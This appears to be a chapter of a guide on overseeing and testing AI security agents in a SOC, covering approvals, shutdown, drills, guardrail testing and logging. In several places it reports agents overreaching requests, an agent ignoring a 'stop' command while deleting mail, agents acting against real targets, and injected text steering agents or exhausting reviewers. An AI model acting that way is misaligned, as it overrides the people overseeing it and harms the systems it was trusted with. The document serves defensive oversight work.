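People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are checking an agent's work properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

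Writing rules in advance doesn't help if the rules only require the agent to ask for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated personal assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action individually let through about 40% of these, compared with 60% for those who first wrote standing rules. The rate was higher with standing rules mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the requests. SOC analysts should know their systems better than these participants did, but a rule set that mostly escalates would still leave them approving actions one by one.

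### What an approver must see

An approval request should let someone judge the action without reconstructing the investigation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information, typically by showing a command instead of its effect on their files. A request to run an installation script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

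A request to isolate the payroll server could fail in the same way:

| Item | Poor version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The EDR command | Cut every connection except the EDR's for one hour |
| Target | SRV-0417 | Payroll server, Tier 1, owned by Finance |
| Evidence | "Ransomware, high confidence" | Links to the EDR alert and login record; no change ticket found; backups not yet checked |
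| Consequences | "May affect availability" | Tonight's pay run stops and 3,000 people may be paid late |
| Rollback | "Reversible" | The analyst on duty can reconnect it in two minutes, but Finance must restart the pay run |

The request should also give a deadline and state what happens if nobody answers. Kang and colleagues would add whether the action is within the agent's authorised domain and how uncertain the agent is.

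The policy engine should fill in the target, consequences and rollback in each approval request from the SOC's own records. If the request relied on the agent's description instead, a hijacked agent could write a misleading one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

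*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when they make its answer easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. A SOC could first show the approver the evidence, record whether they think the attack is real, and then reveal the proposed action. This takes extra time, so it suits actions on production servers better than actions on laptops.

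Kang and colleagues propose that a SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system both approve high-impact actions on accounts. The supervisor knows more about the attack, and the system's owner knows more about what the action will break. If each approved half of the bad requests, and their errors were independent, both would approve a quarter of them. The second approver will probably catch fewer bad requests if they can see that the first has already agreed.

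Dual approval also takes longer. If each approver has a separate queue with a mean wait of 20 minutes, and requests go to both at once, the slower answer takes 30 minutes on average. Sending requests to one approver after the other would take 40. Dual approval also rejects more valid requests. If each approver accepts 90% of them, both accept only about 81%.

### Measuring whether an override would come in time

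An override protects nothing if the only person who can use it is asleep. Kang and colleagues turn this into a probability:

**P_int = Pr(a qualified person overrides the agent within τ)**

where τ is the longest acceptable delay. It should depend on how soon the harm becomes hard to reverse, perhaps an hour for a laptop and five minutes for a server about to run payroll. P_int varies with the agent's level of authority and the time of day. Kang and colleagues would estimate it from logs of how quickly people respond, tests of the override channels and confirmation that on-call staff are available.

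Their audit requires the 95th-percentile override latency, the time within which 95% of overrides happen, to be at most τ. This is the same as requiring a P_int of at least 95%, as long as the SOC counts unanswered attempts as late. If it leaves them out, the measured latency can be low even when nobody answers at night.

Real overrides are rare, so most of the data has to come from drills. In one drill, the agent wrongly isolates a spare computer at a random hour, and the person on duty has to notice, decide what to do and release the computer. The clock starts when the agent acts, not when the person opens the message. Suppose the SOC runs 40 drills, and people succeed in all 30 during the day but only 7 of 10 at night. The overall success rate is 92.5%, but the night-time rate is only 70%, and the agent's authority at night should reflect that 70%.

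A SOC needs 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the true probability of success is at least 95%. After twelve monthly drills without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the probability is at least about 78%. Frequent small drills are therefore more useful than one elaborate annual exercise, though too many will make people treat real alerts as tests.

Approval latency doesn't measure judgement, because an approver who accepts everything immediately gets a perfect score. Ghanem recommends planting known faults among the requests and comparing how often people overrule the agent with how often it is wrong. If 10% of proposals are wrong and the approver rejects 2%, at least four out of five mistakes are being approved. He also recommends scheduling practice without the AI, because people who rarely investigate alone may be unable to take over when they need to.

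The SOC should rehearse the rollback as well as the decision to use it. If a rollback fails in rehearsal or exceeds its time limit, Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's authority until a new test succeeds.

### Stopping the agent

Overriding one action leaves the agent free to take the next, so the SOC also needs a way to stop the agent altogether. Typing "stop" into its chat isn't enough, because the model may fail to follow that instruction like any other. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

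Kang and colleagues require at least two independent shutdown channels, and they require the shutdown to reduce the agent's authority to a safe minimum. One channel could be a switch in the policy engine that refuses every new request. The other could be the EDR's own console, where an administrator disables the account that runs the agent's commands. This second channel still works if the engine has crashed or the agent has found a way around it. It should also end open sessions, since disabling an account may not close existing connections.

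Two shutdown controls are not independent if both need the same login system, because an agent that wrongly isolates a domain controller or disables the analysts' accounts could cut off access to both. At least one control therefore needs an emergency account that works without the company's login servers. Drills should test each control with the other unavailable.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice recommends an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation rapidly "pull the plug", CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. It also asks organisations to limit access, isolate agents from other systems, plan for likely failures, keep logs, and make each action traceable to a particular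 system or user.

The NCSC was responding partly to recent incidents. On 28 July, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That is quick for a human team, but an agent that makes one tool call every three seconds could make 1,200 calls in an hour. A SOC should measure how long it takes to discover the first wrong action separately from how long it then takes to stop the agent completely, because a better switch shortens only the second delay.

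An automatic monitor can halt the agent sooner if, for example, the agent isolates machines unusually fast. Ghanem accepts such a trigger, provided a named person is responsible for its settings. However, an intruder could deliberately set off the trigger to disable the agent. The SOC should be able to stop one agent or one type of action without stopping everything, and should leave basic EDR rules running.

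### Containment left half finished

Stopping an agent doesn't restore the network to its earlier state. If the SOC halts the agent between two steps of a response, the result may be worse than either finishing the response or never starting it.

| State when the agent stops | Danger | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop isolated, stolen account still active | The intruder uses the account elsewhere | An analyst checks the evidence and disables the account |
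| Isolation command sent, no reply from the EDR | Nobody knows whether the laptop is connected | Ask the EDR for the laptop's current state |
| Half the company's passwords reset | Some staff can't log in, and other passwords may still be stolen | A person finishes or pauses the resets, without restoring old passwords |
| Old network route closed, replacement not yet open | A service or the SOC's own monitoring is cut off | Reopen the old route if it is safe, or open the replacement |

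Automatically undoing all of an agent's actions when it is shut down would be dangerous, because it would reconnect infected machines. An attacker who could trigger a shutdown could use it to reconnect every computer the agent had isolated. Leaving the actions in place is usually safer for a few hours, but wrongly isolated machines need quick attention.

If isolations end after an hour unless the agent renews them, stopping the agent will release infected machines within an hour. The policy engine or the EDR should keep the timers, and a shutdown should alert an analyst to every isolation that is about to expire.

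The analyst also needs a reliable list of what the agent has done. The engine should record each action as requested, started, confirmed or reversed, in a log that the agent can't edit. Kang and colleagues also want each rollback procedure to list its dependencies and the order in which to restore systems. Analysts need their own accounts to perform the rollback, since the shutdown may have disabled the account used to isolate the machines.

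### The case against approving every action

Requiring human approval for every action becomes impractical with many agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy thousands of them. If 1,000 agents each escalated one action a day, an approver handling 15 an hour would need about 67 hours to get through one day's requests, or more than eight full shifts. The Singapore Consensus reports Microsoft's position that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

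Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, a SOC would catch more mistakes by auditing a sample of an agent's actions within strict limits than by approving each action. He bases this hypothesis on research into how people lose vigilance, and says it still needs a direct test.

One argument against relying on review after an agent acts is that it can't recover deleted evidence or leaked data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output doesn't reliably reveal its errors either, and that testing can't cover every sequence of actions in advance. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while they work.

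A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows what each side gains and loses. It applied different response policies to 73 attack cases:

| | A person reviews every alert | The AI acts when at least 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

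Automation was much faster but contained about half as many attacks. Raising the required confidence to 95% only reduced wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3 a day. According to the study, one drawback of the automatic policy was that it missed attacks by closing every alert the AI judged benign. A SOC could keep much of the speed by letting the AI isolate laptops but not close alerts. Analysts would then have more alerts to review, and the simulation didn't test this combination.

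The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Ghanem also treats reversibility as the most important criterion and requires approval for serious, irreversible actions. In a SOC, an agent would need approval before wiping a server, deleting evidence or resetting every password, but could isolate laptops under supervision. Limiting approval to such actions keeps requests few enough for the approver to read each one.

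Closing an investigation needs more care than it usually gets. An analyst can reopen a ticket with one click, but nobody will do so without a reason, and the intruder keeps working in the meantime. Antipov argues for limiting an AI's right to close investigations as strictly as its right to block systems. If reviewing every closure takes too long, the SOC can mix a random sample of closed alerts back into the analysts' queue without showing the AI's verdict. If the agent closes 200 alerts a day, two of them real attacks, and analysts recheck 20, they would see a missed attack about every five days. That is enough to reveal the problem over a few weeks but too slow to stop most of the attacks.

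## Testing guardrails before an agent gets authority

A SOC should find as many of an agent's mistakes as it can before the agent can make them on the live network. Published research can only partly replace a SOC's own tests. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

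The tests below start with those that take the least effort and end with those on live machines. The team should fix any fault found at one stage before moving to the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of each rule | The rule gives the expected answer to chosen requests | Whether the expected answer is right |
| Comparison of code with written policy | Missing conditions and extra permissions | Whether the policy suits real incidents |
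| Replay of past incidents | Decisions on the SOC's own data | What the attacker would have done next if the agent had acted differently |
| Simulated network | Effects on the attack and on other services | Effects on real staff and systems |
| Adversarial testing | Ways around the guardrail | That no other ways exist |
| Shadow mode | False alarms and workload on live data | The consequences of the agent's actions |
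| Limited live authority | Whether commands, rollback and supervision work | How the agent handles rare disasters |

### Five measures

The violation rate is the share of test runs in which the agent proposes or executes a forbidden action. A team should report proposals and executions separately, because proposals reflect the agent's behaviour and executions reflect guardrail failures. The false rejection rate is the share of correct actions that the guardrail blocks. The team also needs to measure the share of correct responses completed in time, the added delay and the number of escalations per day.

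A guardrail can score perfectly on some of these measures and still be useless. In a hypothetical test of 100 incidents, 80 require the agent to isolate a laptop within ten minutes, and the other 20 contain injected instructions to isolate a domain controller. The agent proposes the right isolation in all 80 and follows the injected instructions in all 20. The approver makes no mistakes and can handle 15 requests an hour, and the incidents arrive at ten an hour.

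| Guardrail | Runs with a forbidden action executed | False rejection rate | Correct responses completed in time | Mean delay | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 20% | 0% | 100% | None | 0 |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | Not applicable | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 0% | 0% | 57% | 12 minutes | 100 |

Published studies rarely report all five. Shahriar and colleagues found no universally comparable measure other than attack success rate. They also found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computation.

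The violation rate also leaves out mistakes that the rules permit, such as isolating a healthy laptop. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured these mistakes in simulated incidents where the evidence included injected instructions. Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, each handled 40 incidents and could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts.

| Model | Incidents with a wrong containment action | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Overall score |
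|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 54% | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 38% | 3.07 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 43% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 39% | 2.37 |

Sonnet made the fewest wrong containments but had the lowest overall score. The low score was partly fair, because Sonnet took no containment action in 37.5% of incidents. However, the score also capped the penalties for wrong containment, so a model could contain nearly everything and still score well. Barnes warns against using the overall score alone to decide on deployment.

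*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* offers a useful way to test escalations. It sets a daily limit on false alarms, such as ten, and measures the share of attacks a system finds before exceeding that limit. A system therefore can't improve its result by flagging everything. The systems in the study found almost nothing within the limit on two outside sets of logs, so a SOC should repeat the measurement on its own data.

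### Testing each rule

A unit test sends one request to the policy engine and checks that it returns the expected decision. Each rule needs tests with a request it should allow, one it should stop, one with missing data, and one on each side of any limit. With a cap of five isolations an hour, for example, the engine should allow the fifth and stop the sixth. Tests of an approval rule should include an expired approval and a valid approval for a different server.

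The team should also check why the engine refused a request, because an engine that crashes on every request would otherwise pass every test of a forbidden action. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assigns no result to crashed runs and specifies the expected reason for rejecting each deliberately faulty case.

A rule can pass its unit tests and still never apply to the live agent. The system Shaw tested has a rule limiting which addresses an agent may contact. If a request arrives without a destination, the engine treats the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call, so a gateway that omits the destination disables the rule. The test software couldn't send 77% of the usable cases through the route for coding agents, mostly because of its own configuration. A SOC should send its test requests through the same route as the live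 agent's requests.

The next step is to compare the code with the written policy. Tests based on the policy's sentences can miss extra permissions, because no sentence describes a permission that shouldn't exist. *Text2NGAC* (2026) extracts access rules from written policies and tests its checks by planting faults in those rules. The checks initially couldn't detect added permissions. After this was fixed, the structural checks caught about 99% of the planted faults.

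To check for permissions the policy doesn't grant, a SOC can test every combination of the main conditions. With 20 actions, five values for the tier (0 to 3, or missing) and a valid approval present or absent, there are 200 combinations. Someone who didn't write the code should work out the correct answer for each one from the policy. Five more yes-or-no conditions would raise the number to 6,400, and a solver such as Cedar's would then be more practical.

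### Breaking rules on purpose

A rule that never fires during testing has not been tested. In the *SOCpilot* study, two of the policy rules never fired. The team should count how often each rule fires and write new cases for those that never do. Even a rule that fires may be poorly tested if another rule would have blocked the same requests.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would catch a mistake in a guardrail. The team deliberately introduces a small fault into a rule and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they can't detect that fault. For example, the earlier Cedar rule lets the agent isolate machines of Tier 2 or higher without approval. Changing the 2 to a 1 would also let it isolate Tier 1 servers, but tests that covered only domain controllers and office laptops would still pass.

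Of the 343 altered versions of Shaw's two policy engines, 86 (25%) passed all of the more than 1,500 test cases. Some of the changes had no effect on behaviour, so the tests missed a smaller share of the real faults. Five faults were in code that both engines used, so the engines agreed on the wrong answer. Only tests with an expected answer written by a person caught those five.

Tests that compare only decisions can also miss faults. In another experiment, Shaw removed the arguments from requests before they reached the engine. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests found the fault only by comparing the original request with the one the engine received. In a SOC, such a fault could go unnoticed until someone added a rule that depended on the missing argument.

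Generating unusual inputs automatically also helps, mainly by finding faults outside the rules. Shaw's 1,360 generated cases raised the number of detected engine faults only from 243 to 249, but they also found the large-number bug that let requests bypass the engine, which the hand-written cases had missed.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no violations doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

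**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

| Distinct cases with no violations | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Agent-Lock's test had only 15 cases with injections or false logs, so finding no violations in them is compatible with a true violation rate of 18%. To show a rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 cases without a violation, or 473 if it allows one. It should choose the number of cases before testing, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually get a lucky result. After fixing a fault, it should also test with new cases, since the old ones mostly show that the fault is gone.

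Repeating a case adds less information than a new case. If a team runs each case m times, for n runs in total, the results are worth roughly

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Running 15 cases five times each gives 75 runs. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 25 independent cases, and a clean result is compatible with a true rate of 11%. Repeating a test of a coded rule with the same inputs and records adds nothing, because the answer is always the same.

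Variations on a case also aren't fully independent tests. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) has 794 test cases built from 129 incident patterns. If results for cases from the same pattern have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 794 are worth about 220 independent cases. Barnes reports 40 standard incidents per model but lists only 20 standard scenarios for evaluation, so some of the incidents may also have been repeats.

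Even 300 clean cases are too few to test for the most serious mistakes. If an agent proposes 20 containment actions a day, a 1% violation rate means one violation every five days. To show that the agent would try to isolate a domain controller less than once in ten years, a team would need about 219,000 clean cases. It is much more practical to forbid the action in code, test every relevant combination and withhold the permission from the engine's account.

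These calculations are also valid only if the test cases resemble the agent's future work. Testing an agent on three hundred phishing incidents provides almost no evidence of how it handles ransomware.

### Replaying incidents and attacks

To replay a past incident, the team gives the agent the original logs and notes what the agent and the policy engine would have done. The asset inventory and change calendar should also date from the time of the incident, because corrected versions will hide mistakes that the agent would have made with the old ones.

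A recording of a past incident becomes less realistic once the agent acts differently from the analysts. If they isolated a laptop at 02:20 and the agent would have done so at 02:12, the logs from those eight minutes record an attack that the agent might have stopped. Recordings of past incidents also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) test countermeasures by running the attack again instead of relying on a fixed recording. They built three office networks from virtual equipment running the manufacturers' real software. A scripted attacker spread ransomware, moved between machines or stole data. Language-model agents then proposed a countermeasure and turned it into device commands, and the system repeated the same attack. A countermeasure succeeded if fewer steps of the attack worked and the compromised computer could still reach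 another internal machine and a website.

By this test, 46.7% of the 583 countermeasures from the full system succeeded. Network filtering rules succeeded in only 5.8% of 139 attempts, often because the agents put a rule in the wrong part of the network or after another rule that already allowed the traffic. Changes to the computers, such as removing permission to run a tool, succeeded in 63.3% of 341 attempts. Reading the commands would not have revealed most of the placement errors, and the agent assigned to review the commands couldn't reliably find such errors either.

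A SOC could test a guardrail by running the same attack against the agent with and without its rules. If the attack gets further when the rules are active, they are preventing useful containment, even if the agent never breaks them.

*COHORT*'s results have a narrow scope. The attacker followed a script and never reacted to the defence, the computers all ran Linux, and the agents used one small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Repeating the scripted attack on the same network always gave the same outcome, so the five repeats of each scenario measured only variation in the model's output. The two connectivity checks also wouldn't detect that a countermeasure had stopped payroll.

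### Scores in simulated networks and benchmarks

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) penalized the defender for disrupting other services. Their cyber range, a realistic practice network, had 37 machines and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. During each two-hour attack, the defender could shut machines down or restrict their connections. The penalty grew for as long as the attacker controlled a machine or the defender kept one out of service.

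The automated defenders used a simple rule or reinforcement learning, not language models. Five people with experience of log analysis did the same task. With the simulated staff active, the mean costs were:

| Defender | Attacker heading for the payroll server | Attacker exploring more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |
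| Trained with some false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker targeting payroll, doing nothing cost less than any automated defence. False alarms caused by ordinary work were a large part of the problem. Without the simulated staff, the cost for the best automated defender fell from 5,812 to 3,214. A SOC should therefore include normal activity in its tests and always compare the agent with doing nothing. The result depends on the prices assigned to each machine. The figures for human defenders are rough because only two or three people faced each attacker.

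Benchmarks for language-model agents mostly test investigation. Begimher and colleagues, who work for Amazon Web Services, recreated attacks in cloud accounts and tested their own agent. They report that it detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. They give typical ranges of 85–90% and 70–80% for human analysts, but these come from general SOC data, not the same cases. Their figures for each type of attack imply that the agent rejected only about 69% of false alarms overall, slightly below the human range. For malicious files, the type closest to ransomware, it rejected 48%.

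These rates would produce many wrongful isolations in a SOC where most alerts are false. About 60% of the benchmark's cases were attacks. If 10% of a SOC's alerts were real, an agent with the same overall detection and rejection rates would label 97 real attacks and 239 false alarms as malicious in every 1,000 alerts. A "malicious" verdict would be right 29% of the time. By the earlier figures, that is enough to justify isolating a laptop but not a domain controller.

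*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models respond to a break-in. It gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts from ten compromised computers and asked them to find the problems and plan repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4%, and no model found every problem and planned its repair on any of the computers. On average, the models detected 75.4% of the items directly related to the intrusion but only 58.8% of the mechanisms an intruder leaves behind to get back in. An agent that misses one of these mechanisms could reconnect a machine that the attacker still controls.

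Finding an attack without an alert is harder still. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models a database of raw Windows logs to search. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, a model had to find more than half of the malicious activity in every category of attack tactic to pass, and none of the 11 models passed. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells a security operations platform. Newer models would probably score higher on this test and on *SecRespond*. The pass mark is still worth copying, because a model that fails in one category can't pass on a good average.

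### Testing against attackers who adapt

Testing an agent on a fixed set of injected texts shows only whether it resists those texts. A real attacker can see that one attempt failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on a small open model, where up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded against defences that had done well on fixed tests.

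Fixed tests can also make a defence look effective when the model would have resisted the attack without it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to that model looked excellent. A team should therefore also run each test without the guardrail.

Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model, with another copy of itself as the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the highest query limit tested. An agent's resistance rate means little unless the query limit is reported with it.

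An outside attacker usually can't watch a SOC's agent respond to hundreds of attempts, but one who buys the same commercial product can practise on it privately. Testers should therefore have a full copy of the agent and its rules. They should also confirm that their attack method works on an unprotected agent. *RAISED* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that never received enough feedback to improve, and rightly does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

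Checks written in ordinary code can withstand attacks much better than defences that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a coded check of the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking text for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether a containment action is right, so this result is stronger evidence for coded prohibitions than for automated judgement.

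A SOC can test its prohibitions most directly by bypassing the model and sending requests straight to the policy engine. Testers can send any request, as if they had already taken control of the agent. If they can isolate a domain controller this way, the guardrail has failed, even if the agent resists prompt injection well.

That test doesn't cover injected text that persuades the agent to do nothing. To measure this, the team should run the same real attacks with and without injected text and compare the share of correct responses the agent completes. The injected text should fit the incident, because in Barnes's tests injections written to fit the situation caused violations 15–25% of the time, compared with at most 7% for crude ones.

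### Shadow mode and the first live actions

In shadow mode, the agent works on live data, and the system records its proposed actions without executing them. The SOC can see how many actions the agent would propose or escalate each day, how often the engine would block a correct one, and whether the inventory and change calendar are accurate enough for the rules.

Buyers should check whether a product's trial setting still lets the agent act. In the "observe" mode of the system Shaw tested, the engine records its decision but lets every action proceed. That is a reasonable way to introduce rules for an agent that people already trust with those actions, but it would give a new SOC agent full authority with no guardrail. In true shadow mode, the agent's account has no permission to take containment actions.

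In shadow mode, as in live use, analysts should judge alerts before seeing the agent's verdict and recheck a sample of the alerts it would close. At ten containment proposals a day, a month of shadow mode produces about 300, but many will be similar, and there may be no attack on a domain controller in that time.

Shadow mode also can't show what would happen after the agent's first action. If the agent proposes isolating a laptop but the laptop stays connected, the agent will see the attack continue and may propose further steps that isolation would have made unnecessary.

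The agent's first live authority should be small. A team might let the agent isolate up to two laptops an hour in the IT department during office hours, with an analyst watching. This tests the real EDR command, the rollback and the analyst's ability to intervene. At three isolations a day, collecting 300 cases would take about 100 days, so the live trial can supplement the earlier tests but not replace them.

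### An acceptance table

The team should agree on its thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit. The table below gives example thresholds for letting an agent isolate office laptops without approval, with one approver always on duty. The results in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Grant | Limit | Refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions executed | None in at least 299 distinct cases | None in 59–298 cases | Any, or fewer than 59 cases | None in 320 |
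| Runs with a forbidden action proposed | Up to 5% | Over 5%, up to 20% | Over 20% | 3% |
| Healthy laptops isolated per infected one | Up to 4 | Over 4, up to 10 | Over 10 | 3 |
| False rejection rate | Up to 5% | Over 5%, up to 15% | Over 15% | 4% |
| Correct responses completed in time | At least 90% | 75% to under 90% | Under 75% | 84% |
| Delay added without escalation, 95th percentile | Up to 5 seconds | Over 5, up to 60 seconds | Over 60 seconds | 2 seconds |
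| Escalations per day | Up to 120 | 121–240 | Over 240 | 150 |
| Rule coverage | Every rule fired and the tests caught every harmful planted fault | Gaps only in rules for actions the agent won't have | Any other gap | No gaps |

The figures of 59 and 299 cases correspond to upper limits of 5% and 1% on the true violation rate. If escalations are spread evenly over the day, an approver who can handle 15 an hour takes about six minutes on average to answer at 120 a day, and 12 minutes at 240. The table allows several wrongful isolations for each correct one because isolating a laptop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. That row would have to be far stricter for a payroll server.

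The agent's worst test result decides how much authority it gets, because a short delay can't make up for a forbidden action. The agent in the example gets limited authority because it completed too few responses in time and escalated too often. Suppose the team then finds that most of the late responses were laptop isolations that matched no rule and waited for an approver at night. Adding a rule that permits those isolations could reduce both late responses and escalations. The agent may isolate only the IT department's laptops, up to two an hour, until it passes a new set of tests with the revised rules.

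## Updating the rules as threats, systems and models change

Test results apply only to the combination of agent, rules and network that was tested, and all three keep changing. A rule set that passed every test in January can give wrong answers by June even if nobody has edited it.

### Why rule sets go out of date

There are four main causes, and each shows up in different data:

| Cause | Example | Signal |
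|---|---|---|
| New attacks | Intruders start using a remote-support tool that no rule covers | More requests that match no rule, and more containment that analysts do by hand |
| Changed systems | Payroll moves onto a former test server | Machines that the EDR sees but the inventory lacks, or traffic that doesn't fit a machine's recorded role |
| A changed model or tool | The EDR's isolation command starts accepting groups of machines | Different answers to a fixed set of test cases, or a changed tool description |
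| Accumulated exceptions | Forty temporary permissions that nobody removed | A growing share of actions that only an exception permits |

Requests that match no rule can point to new attacks, but only to those the agent recognises, because it proposes no action against an attack it misses. So the team also has to read reports of attacks on other organisations, work out which action its agent would have needed to take, and check whether a rule allows it.

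Changes to systems are easy to miss when nobody reviews permissions after launch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contract systems and checks those permissions only once. Other agents start relying on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. A SOC can catch some of these changes by comparing its records with the live network every night.

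A vendor that hosts the model may change it without any action by the SOC. To detect changes, the SOC can rerun a fixed set of cases every day and check whether the answers vary more than usual. It can also count mistakes on live alerts, provided the alarm threshold allows for chance. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates one laptop a day on average, and the errors are independent. Four or more will occur on about 2% of days, so an alarm at four would go off about seven times a year even if the error rate stayed the same. An alarm at six would go off by chance once in four or five years, and would typically still catch a rise to five errors a day within three days.

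Exceptions accumulate because reviewers compare each new version of the rules only with the previous one. Each version may add one reasonable permission, but after forty versions the agent may have a combination of permissions that nobody would have approved. A solver such as Cedar's can compare the current rules with the last version that somebody reviewed in full and list every permission the agent has gained since then. Running this comparison once a quarter is probably often enough.

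### What an investigation needs from the logs

Suppose that at 23:40 on a Tuesday the agent isolates a network engineer's laptop because of a malware alert. The alert is a false alarm caused by a diagnostic tool. The engineer was halfway through replacing the firewall settings at a warehouse, and the warehouse loses its connection for 50 minutes. To find out why this happened, an investigator needs several records:

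| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every request, including refused and malformed ones | What the agent tried to do |
| The facts the engine looked up, and their age | Whether the engine used a wrong or stale record |
| The version of the rule set, and which rules fired | Which rule allowed or stopped the action |
| The approver's decision and what the request showed | Whether the approver had enough information |
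| The EDR's reply | What happened to the machine |
| The model's version, instructions, inputs and outputs | What led to the proposal |

Addington records the version of the rules with every decision, together with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the rules' text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also record the state of the network. This is just as important, because without it an investigator can't tell which facts the engine applied the rules to.

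In Addington's published procedure, the engine returns an error when a request has an invalid format but doesn't write a log entry. The engine should log these requests too, because a rise in them may be the earliest sign that the model has changed.

The investigator can start by running the logged request and facts through the logged version of the rules. A coded engine should return the same answer for the same input, so a different answer means the engine has a bug or the log is incomplete. If the answer is the same, the investigator checks whether the facts were true. If they were, either the rule needs changing or the agent chose poorly among the actions the rules allowed.

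The same method doesn't work on the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently when given an identical prompt, so the SOC has to keep the original inputs and outputs. These take up far more space than the engine's decisions. At 8,000 tool calls a day, decision records of 2 kilobytes each total 16 megabytes, while 100 kilobytes of context per call total 800 megabytes. A team could keep the decisions for years and the full context for a few months.

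A SOC also has to be able to search its logs under pressure. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian government networks, built its August 2026 logging guidance around whether an organisation can use its logs during an attack. A SOC can test this by choosing one isolation from last month and timing how long an analyst takes to explain it.

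### One change, from diagnosis to release

In the engineer's case, the rule has a gap. Rerunning the request gives the same answer, and the facts are correct. The inventory correctly lists the machine as an ordinary office laptop. The engine checked for a change ticket, but it searched for tickets that named the laptop, and the engineer's ticket named only the firewall.

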